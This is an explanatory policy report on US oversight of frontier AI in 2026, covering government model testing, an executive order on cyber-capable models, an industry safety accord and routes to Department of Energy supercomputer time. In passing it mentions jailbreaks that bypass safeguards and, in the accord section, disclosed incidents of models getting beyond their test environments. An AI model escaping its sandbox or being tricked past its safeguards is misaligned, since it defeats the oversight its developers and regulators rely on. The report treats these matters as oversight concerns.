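Under the agreements, the center can test models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* explains that the center looks mainly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

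Developers frequently give the center a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. To see why, suppose evaluators ask a model to break into 100 simulated networks. The version on sale refuses 90 times and succeeds in 4 of the other 10 attempts. Without safeguards, the model tries all 100 and succeeds in 40. The first result shows roughly what an ordinary customer could do with the model, and the second shows what could happen if someone stole it or found a reliable way to trick it into complying. A buyer who hears only that "the government tested this model" doesn't know which test took place, or whether the tested version is the one for sale.

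The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of still-unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements. The total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, and one model may account for several of them. It also doesn't show how often developers changed a model as a result, because NIST describes any product improvements as voluntary.

Outsiders can no longer check much of this. Tillipman recounts that, about a week after Trump signed the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while they put the order into effect. Testing continued internally, according to Tillipman. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Officials had finished the main part of that work, a testing framework, by early August, but the center was still not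 publishing in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The pause seems to have lasted longer than its stated reason justifies.

The center is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart. At its pace of two evaluations a month, it would have a little over $400,000 for each if it did nothing else. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that the center lacks the staff and computing power that big technology companies have for rigorous testing. She thought the new agreements could bring it more resources. Congress has not given the center a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could presumably close it without repealing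 a law.

Its leadership has changed often. In April 2026 officials pushed out a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported that by November officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

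Supporters of the move think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But the White House is in a dispute with one of the companies whose models the center tests, and as long as the center publishes nothing, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a finding changed for political reasons.

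### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model it called "far ahead" of others in cybersecurity and offered only to selected organizations. Banks, utilities and governments worried about what such a model could do to their systems. On June 2 Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a process for models of this kind. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lists the steps.

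Officials first develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Neither the tests nor the threshold covers biological or chemical weapons, although Commerce's center tests for both. A model that could help design a pathogen but had weak cyber capabilities would fall below the threshold.

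The director of the NSA then decides whether a particular model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and others. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model, but Tillipman points out that the order doesn't require the director to wait for a request. She describes the designation as closer to a "classified risk label" than a seal of approval.

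If a model is covered, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public gets the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. In return for access, the government is to protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.

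The developer and the government choose those partners together. The aim is to let organizations that run critical infrastructure find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use the model. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help agencies, local governments, rural hospitals and community banks get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, and no standard that the model must meet. If the NSA finds something alarming during its 30 days, section 3 gives it no power to demand a fix or stop the release.

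Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer of licensing power, but the disclaimer covers only "this section". The order separately preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including Commerce's control of exports and every agency's ability to choose what it buys.

Tillipman objects mainly to the secrecy. Officials share assessments "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see the assessment of their own model, and the order gives them no way to challenge a designation in court. She accepts that the test questions must stay secret, because developers would otherwise game them, but she thinks the government could publish its methods and explain what the designation means. Under her proposal, Commerce's center would keep the public standard, the NSA would add a classified annex on threats, and accredited outside assessors would do some of the testing.

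The case for the NSA is that it knows more than a standards agency about how foreign governments attack computer networks, and Tillipman concedes that it should supply that knowledge. But her proposal would suit agency buyers better. Currently, a contracting officer who learns that a model is "covered" knows that the NSA considers it a powerful hacking tool, but not how powerful it is or whether the developer's safeguards keep ordinary users from hacking with it.

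### The framework that officials finished in August

The order also required a voluntary framework to turn these steps into working arrangements with developers. Officials finished it by the August 1 deadline. The White House invited companies to a briefing on August 4, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the official who confirmed the framework was final would not describe its contents.

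The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, sent a coalition letter arguing that members of Congress need to read the framework to write laws on frontier AI. The framework remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers and whether companies that join may still share models with foreign governments.

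No official list of participants is public either. The NSA's deputy director would not name them in August (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). OpenAI had said within days of the order that it would give the government early access to its covered models. Anthropic praised the order as "an important step", but that statement did not commit it to taking part. Secrecy creates a particular problem for smaller developers. Semafor noted that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join a program without having seen its terms.

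### One model's route to release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 that summer, after Trump signed the order but before the framework was finished, so officials were still improvising.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
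| June 26 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared a broad launch |

The June 12 directive was mandatory and relied on export-control law. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for all customers. The government and the company had disagreed about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards.

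Two weeks later, OpenAI was planning to give everyone access to GPT-5.6 at once. Before launch, it showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and they asked it to begin with a limited preview. OpenAI agreed and told the government which partners would get access. On June 29, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) described the model as waiting for government approval. The reported approval came 12 days after the preview began. The order's 30-day limit would not have restricted that wait, because it applies only to the period before partners get a model.

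Whether this amounted to licensing is disputed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that no company could treat a government request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports much of its argument. However, OpenAI had welcomed the order before Commerce acted against Anthropic, and a company might reasonably accept a 12-day delay to please a large customer. Outsiders don't know what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

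Conner also worries that officials could secretly favor political allies when choosing the partners. He raises this as a hypothetical and gives no example, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because neither the rules nor the list of partners is published.

The episode gave an agency that wanted to buy GPT-5.6 little usable information. The agency could read that the administration had cleared the model, but not what officials had tested, whether the safeguards were on, whether the NSA had designated the model, or what, if anything, OpenAI had changed during those 12 days.

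### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with Commerce's center, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

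Each company agreed to four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) during training and deployment, and keeps the models from hacking into systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the problems they find get fixed.

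These commitments address model safety much more directly than most of GSA's clause does, and they also cover training, which the clause leaves out. Several signatories had good reason to include training, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments.

The accord is not law, however. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six auditors could examine six companies in six different ways. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its own auditor. That is normal in financial auditing, but financial auditors follow common standards. The accord's signatories have only agreed to meet and develop such standards for AI.

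The accord's text sets out the four layers. Administration officials later met with the signatories on December 3 and settled several deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
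| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the one for minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate. The board committees are supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, which leaves them little evidence to review at a first meeting. Companies can meet the December deadlines by hiring people and announcing a process, before anyone has tested whether the controls work.

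The auditors' reports go to the company's board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise describes a system of corporate self-policing. An agency would have to ask the company for an auditor's findings, and the accord would not require the company to share them.

### Whether a supplier has to take part

Neither the June order nor the accord makes participation a condition of federal business. The order's only instruction about grants is for OMB to look for money that could go to applicants developing AI tools that find software flaws. Published descriptions of GSA's clause mention the government's right to test a model but no duty to join Commerce's program, the NSA's process or the accord. A company would therefore not breach its GSA contract merely by missing the December 31 deadline for hiring an auditor.

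Other evidence from June supports this. Tillipman said agencies could make participation a minimum requirement in a solicitation or an advantage in scoring, but she gave no example of an agency that had done so. OpenAI was also proposing a "procurement gate" in a blueprint for federal AI rules, which suggests that agencies did not already have one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, replied that the gate and the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations depend on prerequisites that OpenAI had not spelled out.

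None of this rules out a requirement in an individual solicitation, a classified contract, an award of supercomputer time or the unpublished framework. The closest known rule is NSPM-11, a national security memorandum that Trump issued within days of the June order. It requires defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. Refusing a test might count toward such a pattern, depending on what those policies require.

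An agency can ask about testing without waiting for a government-wide rule. In its solicitation, it could ask whether government evaluators have tested the exact version on offer, when they tested it, and whether the safeguards were on. It could also ask the developer to let Commerce's center share the results in confidence. A reseller may not know the answers, so the agency should also ask the developer before it signs.

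## Applying for time on a government supercomputer

A company that wants public computing time must apply for it, usually in competition with universities and national laboratories. Any conditions on this support come from the call for proposals, the user agreement or the award itself. In its documents, DOE asks a lot about the quality of the research and the security of the machine, but almost nothing about what a model trained on the machine will be able to do.

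### The routes open to a company

DOE's laboratories measure awards of computing time in node-hours. A node is one server in a supercomputer, so a job that runs on 1,000 nodes for ten hours uses 10,000 node-hours. The two most important machines here are Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois.

The largest program is INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which allocates up to 60 percent of the time on both machines. The *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026), from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier, invites applications from industry, universities and government laboratories. Applicants can be based outside the United States and can have any source of funding. For 2027, INCITE expects to award each project between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours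 on a machine. Projects can last up to three years, but teams must submit a renewal proposal for each year after the first. INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* rule out extensions beyond the approved term.

DOE's ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC) allocates another 10 to 30 percent of the time on Frontier, Aurora and two smaller machines. DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* estimated that 20 million node-hours would be available on Frontier for the year from July 2026. ALCC awards time but no money, so applicants need their own funding, and the work has to fit a DOE research priority such as fusion or nuclear physics. A company doesn't officially need a DOE sponsor, but DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ* asks for the name of a program manager or project sponsor and warns that projects without input from the sponsoring program "will not be competitive". A company with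 no contacts at DOE would therefore do well to find some before writing a proposal.

In its 2025 round, ALCC awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects, an average of about 680,000 per project. The winners included eight industry partners, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

Facility directors can also award time at their own discretion. These awards are usually small, and teams use them to test their code and gather performance data for an application for more time. OLCF's *Getting Started* put the discretionary share at about 10 percent of the hours on Summit, Frontier's predecessor. A facility may also grant discretionary time to advance its own strategic goals, which could plausibly include attracting a well-known AI company. This appears to be the free route with the least outside review.

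Argonne has a separate program for AI projects that aren't yet ready for INCITE or ALCC. Winners get computing time and help from Argonne's staff and a postdoctoral researcher whom the facility pays, according to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026). A small company might value the researcher more than the computing time.

The National AI Research Resource is a public-private effort to widen researchers' access to computing. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation said it was establishing an operations center for the program, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. Because the program is meant to widen access, a frontier developer seems more likely to donate computing to it than to receive any. A smaller company can ask the foundation whether it is eligible before planning a project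 that depends on the program.

Since November 2026, companies have also been able to buy time on Lux, a new AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge that the chipmaker AMD helped finance. OLCF reserves half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year for the Genesis Mission and sells the other half.

| Route | Who can apply | Size of award | Who decides | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Researchers in any country, including in industry | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Outside panel, facility staff, then an awards committee | Call for 2027 closed June 15, awards due in November |
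| ALCC | Researchers with their own funding, including in industry | About 680,000 node-hours on average in 2025 | Outside reviewers, facility staff, then DOE program managers | Current awards run from July 2026 to June 2027 |
| Discretionary time | Mainly teams preparing a larger project | Usually small | The facility | Open all year |
| Paid time on Lux | Public and private partners | At least 175,000 node-hours per six months | The facility | Open, with projects starting in any month |

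DOE also says on its Genesis Mission website that it will open parts of the Genesis platform to "qualified researchers, innovators, and companies". It doesn't explain there how a company would qualify.

### From proposal to first run

A company that wants to train a model to predict how new alloys crack would first apply for discretionary time on Frontier. It would use that time to measure how well its own code runs at scale, because an INCITE application should include those measurements, and data from similar software counts for less.

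The company then has about two months to submit a full proposal. INCITE's *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors* call for a one-page summary, a narrative of at most 15 pages, a management plan and a table that shows how many node-hours each milestone will need. The team must also explain why it needs such a large machine, typically by showing that its work will use at least 20 percent of some part of it, such as its processors or its memory. Applicants from industry must summarize the economic or strategic benefit to their business, and reviewers may count business impact as well as scientific impact when deciding who gets the free computing time.

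An international panel of experts judges the merit and potential impact of INCITE proposals, and impact matters most. Facility staff assess whether the code is ready and the request is reasonable. A committee of INCITE's manager and facility leaders then makes the awards. ALCC's reviewers do similar work, but DOE program managers help choose the winners, and they also consider how well a project responds to DOE's and the nation's priorities. An administration that wanted to favor a certain kind of AI research would probably find ALCC easier to steer than INCITE.

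After an award, every institution on the team must sign a user agreement with the laboratory before its researchers can log in. A company that takes too long to sign can lose the award. The proposal must identify any sensitive data or export-controlled software. OLCF makes users responsible for following export law and denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. China isn't on that list, although other export rules may apply. Parts of OLCF's policy guide still describe job scheduling on Titan, a machine from 2012, so a company should check the current terms with the laboratory.

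INCITE opened its 2027 call in April 2026, about nine months before projects start in January. That is a long wait for a company that updates its models every few months.

Once work begins, OLCF requires the lead researcher to file a report every quarter. If a report is a month late, the project can't submit new jobs, and if it is three months late, everyone on the project loses access to all of the facility's machines. Teams can also lose time they don't use. An INCITE team that has used only 5 percent of its hours by May 1 can forfeit up to 30 percent of what remains, and ALCC takes back some unused time on November 1 and March 1. DOE can enforce conditions on these awards, but the ones it enforces most precisely concern reporting and unused time.

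### Free and published, or paid and private

A company's most important choice is whether to keep the results secret. Computing time for non-proprietary work is free, but OLCF's terms require users to make their "best efforts" to publish the results in a journal or conference proceedings. If the company wants to designate its results as proprietary, INCITE charges it the full cost of the time under a separate agreement. INCITE puts both kinds of proposal through the same peer review.

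ALCC doesn't accept projects that need a proprietary agreement. Instead, it offers companies an industrial partnership agreement, which allows "some proprietary work" as long as they release a meaningful list of results and data. The rules don't specify how much is meaningful, so a company has to agree on that with the facility before submitting its proposal.

| | Open research | Mixed work under ALCC | Proprietary work |
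|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Free | No full-cost agreement | Full cost |
| What the company must publish | Results, with best efforts | A meaningful list of results and data | Not the results it designates as proprietary |
| Outside review | Yes under INCITE and ALCC | Yes | Yes under INCITE |

OLCF sells time on Lux at what it calls the DOE User Facility rate, but its page for prospective customers doesn't list the rate in dollars. At a hypothetical $10 per node-hour, the minimum six-month commitment would cost $1.75 million.

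These rules predate the practice of selling access to a model while keeping its weights secret, and they don't fit it well. A company can use its own secret software and training data on an INCITE award without making the work proprietary, because that classification depends on the project's outputs rather than its inputs. Suppose our company trains its alloy model for free, publishes a good paper about the model's accuracy, and then sells access to the model. The company could argue that the paper was the result and has been published. DOE could answer that the weights are also data generated on its machine, so keeping them secret makes the use proprietary. DOE's reading is better, because INCITE's definition covers "data or results". But a company could easily adopt the other reading in good faith, and a reviewer who sees a published paper may never ask about the weights.

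### Who owns the weights

OLCF's terms for open research let a user's institution claim title to an invention made there, while the government keeps rights to it. Teams with Genesis awards also typically keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

Neither arrangement clearly settles who may use a model. The weights may not count as an invention even if the training method does, and OLCF's terms don't mention them. The company most likely keeps the weights, because it produced them and no term in the policies transfers them to the government. DOE's right to run the finished model without paying is much less certain. An agency that expects to use a model trained on a government supercomputer should say so in the award and mention the weights explicitly.

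A company should also remove its files promptly. Once a user's account is gone, OLCF reserves the right to delete the user's data or transfer it to others "working on the same or similar project". That makes sense for a shared climate dataset, where a new student takes over from an old one, but a company might be alarmed to find that the policy also covers its model.

### How far a million node-hours goes

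Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, so it is possible to estimate what an award can produce. Assume that a Frontier node can perform at most 1.5 × 10¹⁵ half-precision operations per second, and that training uses 35 percent of this capacity. One million node-hours would then yield:

1,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations

Training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations by an outside estimate. A million node-hours on Frontier would supply about 0.4 percent of that. The full training would take about 265 million node-hours, or 13 years of ALCC's entire Frontier pool of 20 million node-hours a year.

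An award of this size can still support serious work. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights) for each token of text. At that rate, a million node-hours could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 4.5 trillion tokens. Silvia Crivelli, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, won 200,000 Frontier node-hours for work on clinical language models that would support public health surveillance, according to Berkeley Lab's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program*. On the same assumptions, that is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on nine trillion tokens. An award could also support many smaller experiments, such as adapting an existing open model to chemistry or measuring how its behavior changes during training.

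A million node-hours on Frontier could not support a new flagship model. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* notes that Frontier has already been used to train trillion-parameter models. But a million node-hours would train a model of that size on only about 315 billion tokens if it used all its parameters for every token, which is far too few to train it well. A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, could be trained on more tokens.

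The minimum purchase of paid time on Lux, 175,000 node-hours, would yield about 8.8 × 10²⁴ operations at the same utilization, more than four times as many as a million node-hours on Frontier. Each Lux node has eight AMD chips, and each chip can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ training operations per second. These are 8-bit rather than 16-bit operations, so the real advantage over Frontier is smaller. All the time for sale in a year would yield about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or 18 percent of the Grok 4 figure, but no customer can buy all of it because AMD will use some. A frontier developer that needed government computing for a large training run would still probably try Lux before INCITE.

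### Genesis-Science-1

On July 22, 2026, DOE and Arcee AI, an American developer of open models, announced Genesis-Science-1, a language model for scientific research in the trillion-parameter class. It is DOE's most prominent model project and is easily mistaken for one trained on public supercomputers. DOE and Arcee planned to release the model's weights and a technical report later in the year. The model is supposed to repair old scientific code, restart failed simulations and keep a record that other researchers can check.

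Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) says the company "has secured the compute" and will handle the training itself. It doesn't name the machine or the price, and DOE's *About Genesis-Science-1*, which Argonne hosts, doesn't name a training machine either. Arcee's wording suggests that it got the computing from somewhere other than a DOE allocation, but doesn't rule out a government machine. The program has also invited infrastructure providers to offer extra training capacity, so Arcee may use several providers.

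DOE mainly contributes expertise and data. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, laboratory scientists supply materials and research tasks, design evaluations and check the model's results. Outside contributors can also offer data. They keep ownership of it and propose the terms of use.

DOE reviews its own materials before they enter the program, and applications from outside contributors go through five stages, including one on legal rights and handling. Under Arcee's original timetable, contributors of basic training data had to apply by August 6 and deliver by August 20, which left only two weeks for both selection and delivery. In *U.S. Department of Energy Launches the Genesis Open Models Initiative* (2026), DOE moved the first deadline to August 14 and said more rounds would follow every three months.

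None of the announcements describes a similar review of the finished model before Arcee releases it. The planned evaluations focus on whether the model does sound scientific work. People must approve decisions involving safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and the model won't have blanket access to DOE's systems. But those controls are in the software around the model, and someone who downloads the weights can run them without it. DOE acknowledges that each institution using an open model has to design and enforce its own controls. This may be a reasonable risk for a model that mainly repairs Fortran code. But DOE also wants its open models to be useful in biology, where it would be sensible to test for dangerous capabilities before release, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

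### Looking for a model-safety condition

INCITE's call, ALCC's call and FAQ, and OLCF's policies contain no requirement to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to have anyone review it before release. They have general rules on data security but none specifically for model weights. An individual award or a signed user agreement could add such terms. The existing terms that come closest are these:

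| Term | What it requires | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons work | Users may not use the machines for information on designing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons | Restricts the project's work, not what the finished model could help someone do |
| Ban on malicious software | Users may not intentionally introduce or use viruses and similar programs | Doesn't cover a model that can write them later |
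| Export control | Users must follow US export law | Protects weights only if that law covers them |
| Cybersecurity controls | The facilities follow a moderate federal security standard | OLCF doesn't guarantee that nobody else will access a user's data |
| Removal of risky users | OLCF may revoke access for a "security, safety, or operational risk" | Concerns the user's conduct at the facility |

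The word "safety" can mislead in the last row too. The accompanying rules tell users to protect the health and safety of other people at the laboratory. An official might try to use this term to stop a dangerous training run, but the company would have a good argument that it was never meant for that.

The ban on malicious software could obstruct safety work, because an evaluator may have to let a model try to write a computer virus to find out whether it can. The rule would burden an honest company that runs such tests, which would need the facility's permission in advance, but not a company that never tested its model.

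The security of model weights depends heavily on the user. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility tells researchers to set their own file permissions, and some of its staff can read everything on the system. One of its storage areas is for sharing files with people outside a project. These arrangements suit open science, since most users plan to publish their data, but they are less suitable for the only copy of a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release.

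Under DOE's pricing rules, if the department treats secret weights as proprietary results, a company pays full cost for its computing time if it withholds a dangerous model and nothing if it releases the model. DOE could exempt weights withheld for safety reasons from the charge. It would need to check such claims, because otherwise any company could get free computing for a commercial model by calling it dangerous.

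### Signs of a poor award

The clearest warning sign is a company using free supercomputer time to make a closed product. Outsiders can look for this by comparing the award announcement with what the company later released. If the company published only a short paper and sells the resulting model, officials should be able to explain why the work was not proprietary. Some benefit to the company is fine, and INCITE asks about it, but the public should also get something it can use, such as data, code or a detailed account of what failed.

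Reviewers should also be suspicious when a company could easily have done the work on its own computers, because INCITE is for research that typically can't happen anywhere else. A proposal to train an ordinary chatbot doesn't qualify just because it needs a lot of processors, and a company with large data centers should have to explain what Frontier offers that its own facilities don't.

A large discretionary award deserves a closer look than a large INCITE award, because fewer outsiders may have examined it. A project whose milestones count only training runs and tokens also deserves a closer look, because the team can report perfect progress every quarter without learning anything. A milestone such as "predict the failure of 50 alloys that were not in the training data" gives reviewers a result they can check.

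Applicants who propose to release a model's weights should say who will test the model beforehand and what result would delay the release. DOE doesn't ask for this on its forms, but a reviewer can, and a clear answer is much easier to get before the award than after the training run.

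## Partnerships between AI companies and the Department of Energy

A company can work with DOE's laboratories without winning a competitive allocation. It can sign a memorandum, pledge computing or models to the Genesis Mission, join a research team or help pay for a machine. Officials tend to call all of these arrangements partnerships, although they commit the two sides to very different things. DOE's published terms include one clear model-safety condition, but it is in a template for research teams and probably doesn't apply to the models that frontier developers build for themselves.

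### The President's instructions on partners

Trump's order of November 24, 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Secretary of Energy to build a shared platform of supercomputers, cloud computing, AI models, scientific data and automated laboratories. Trump expected some of these resources to come from outside the government, so section 5(c) covers partners with "advanced AI, data, or computing capabilities".

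| Subject | What the Secretary must do | What Trump left open |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of agreement | Develop "standardized partnership frameworks", including cooperative research agreements and agreements on using data and sharing models | Which form suits which partner |
| Intellectual property | Set "clear policies for ownership, licensing, trade-secret protections, and commercialization" | Who owns what |
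| Data access and cybersecurity | Apply "uniform and stringent" data rules and security standards to outsiders, including on classification, privacy and export control | Whether model weights need more protection than other files |
| Vetting | Ensure the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators | What would disqualify a partner |

The vetting applies to people and organizations, so a company could pass every check on its owners and staff and still bring a model that nobody had tested for dangerous capabilities. Trump also wanted partnerships to "maximize public benefit". An official could cite that phrase to justify a safety condition, but it doesn't require one.

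These duties fall on the Secretary, not on companies. LawAI, a research group on AI law, notes that the order can't provide new funding or legal authority, but sees it as a good opportunity to modernize oversight of research that could be misused.

The Secretary of Energy must report to the President every year, starting by November 24, 2026. The report must cover the scope and results of partnerships with companies, including anything the partnerships commercialize. Trump's list of required topics doesn't include incidents or dangerous capabilities, and he did not require the Secretary to publish the report.

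### The 24 memoranda

On December 18, 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with chipmakers, cloud providers and a few smaller groups. Meta was not on the list. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) described the signatories as "interested in collaborating". Each had either answered a public request for information or already had a project with DOE or its laboratories.

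DOE's description of its memoranda with 24 organizations mentions no machine time, no payment and no service that a signatory has to deliver, so it doesn't show that the signatories gained the use of the national laboratories' supercomputers. Kratsios called the memoranda "24 new research partnerships", but a memorandum of understanding usually records only an intention to work together. The parties settle money, data and computing in later agreements, and an outsider would need to see those to know what OpenAI or xAI has arranged with DOE.

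At the time, DOE appeared to want AI companies' computers more than the companies wanted DOE's. OpenAI presented itself as a supplier, saying it wanted to "enable more researchers to use frontier AI models", according to FedScoop. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, hopes to speed up research a hundredfold. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) reported that this would be possible only with the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reported that Gil has been particularly vocal about the government's shortage of such machines.

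### The consortium

In February 2026 DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring companies, nonprofits and laboratories together. According to the department, the consortium's administrator is TechWerx, an intermediary that the research institute RTI International operates for DOE. In July the consortium consisted of all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear security sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. By November Gil put the number of participating organizations at around 70.

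The consortium handles contract paperwork and meetings. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* (2026) describes a separate DOE team, with a representative from each laboratory, that makes technical judgments. The team's rotating six-person council assesses new partnerships "from a technical perspective" and matches companies with projects. The team also offers what it calls hooks, software connections that let a partner plug its own data, models or computers into the Genesis platform.

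DOE doesn't list model safety among the council's tasks, though an assessment of technical fit could include it. DOE says the consortium's working groups cover data standards, computing, robotics, training and "AI Model Development and Validation". Scientists normally use "validation" to mean checking that a model's predictions are right, so a model that correctly predicted which mutations would help a virus spread would pass.

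In its descriptions of the consortium, DOE does not mention any duty to test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents. A membership agreement could impose such a duty, so officials should read the agreement before treating a company's membership as evidence of good practice.

### Who gives what

| Party | What it gives | What it can get |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that pledge to the consortium | Computing, models, tokens and expertise, plus some direct funding | Contact with laboratory scientists, new users, expert feedback |
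| Companies on research teams | Staff and data, and a share of the cost where DOE requires one | Federal money, project data, some computing, rights in the resulting models |
| Companies that help finance a machine | Part of the cost | Time on the machine |
| DOE and its laboratories | Supercomputers, data, scientists and research money | Models, computing credits, a license to use results |
| Other agencies | Data, facilities and research money | Use of the Genesis platform |

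The two headline totals are $2.5 billion from companies and more than $5 billion from federal agencies. Neither is a sum of cash.

The Department of Energy (2026) put consortium members' commitments at more than $800 million in July, and the total rose to $2.4 billion in October and $2.5 billion in November. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD account for most of the total, with $1.5 billion of the October pledges that Wilkinson reported. Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

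Most of this seems to consist of products, and their stated value depends on the price the company uses. If OpenAI counts its $200 million at list price, the same tokens would cost agencies $100 million under its OneGov deal, which already gives them half off. The cost to OpenAI would be lower still if scientists didn't use all of the tokens.

The federal total of more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission includes existing resources and planned spending. More than 15 agencies are contributing research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and facilities, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). NASA, for example, is offering more than 150 petabytes of telescope and spacecraft data that it had already paid to collect. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion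 the next year, according to FedScoop, so most of its contribution was still planned when officials announced it. The competition for research teams was worth $293 million, which would average about $1 million per award if all of it went to the first 278 awards.

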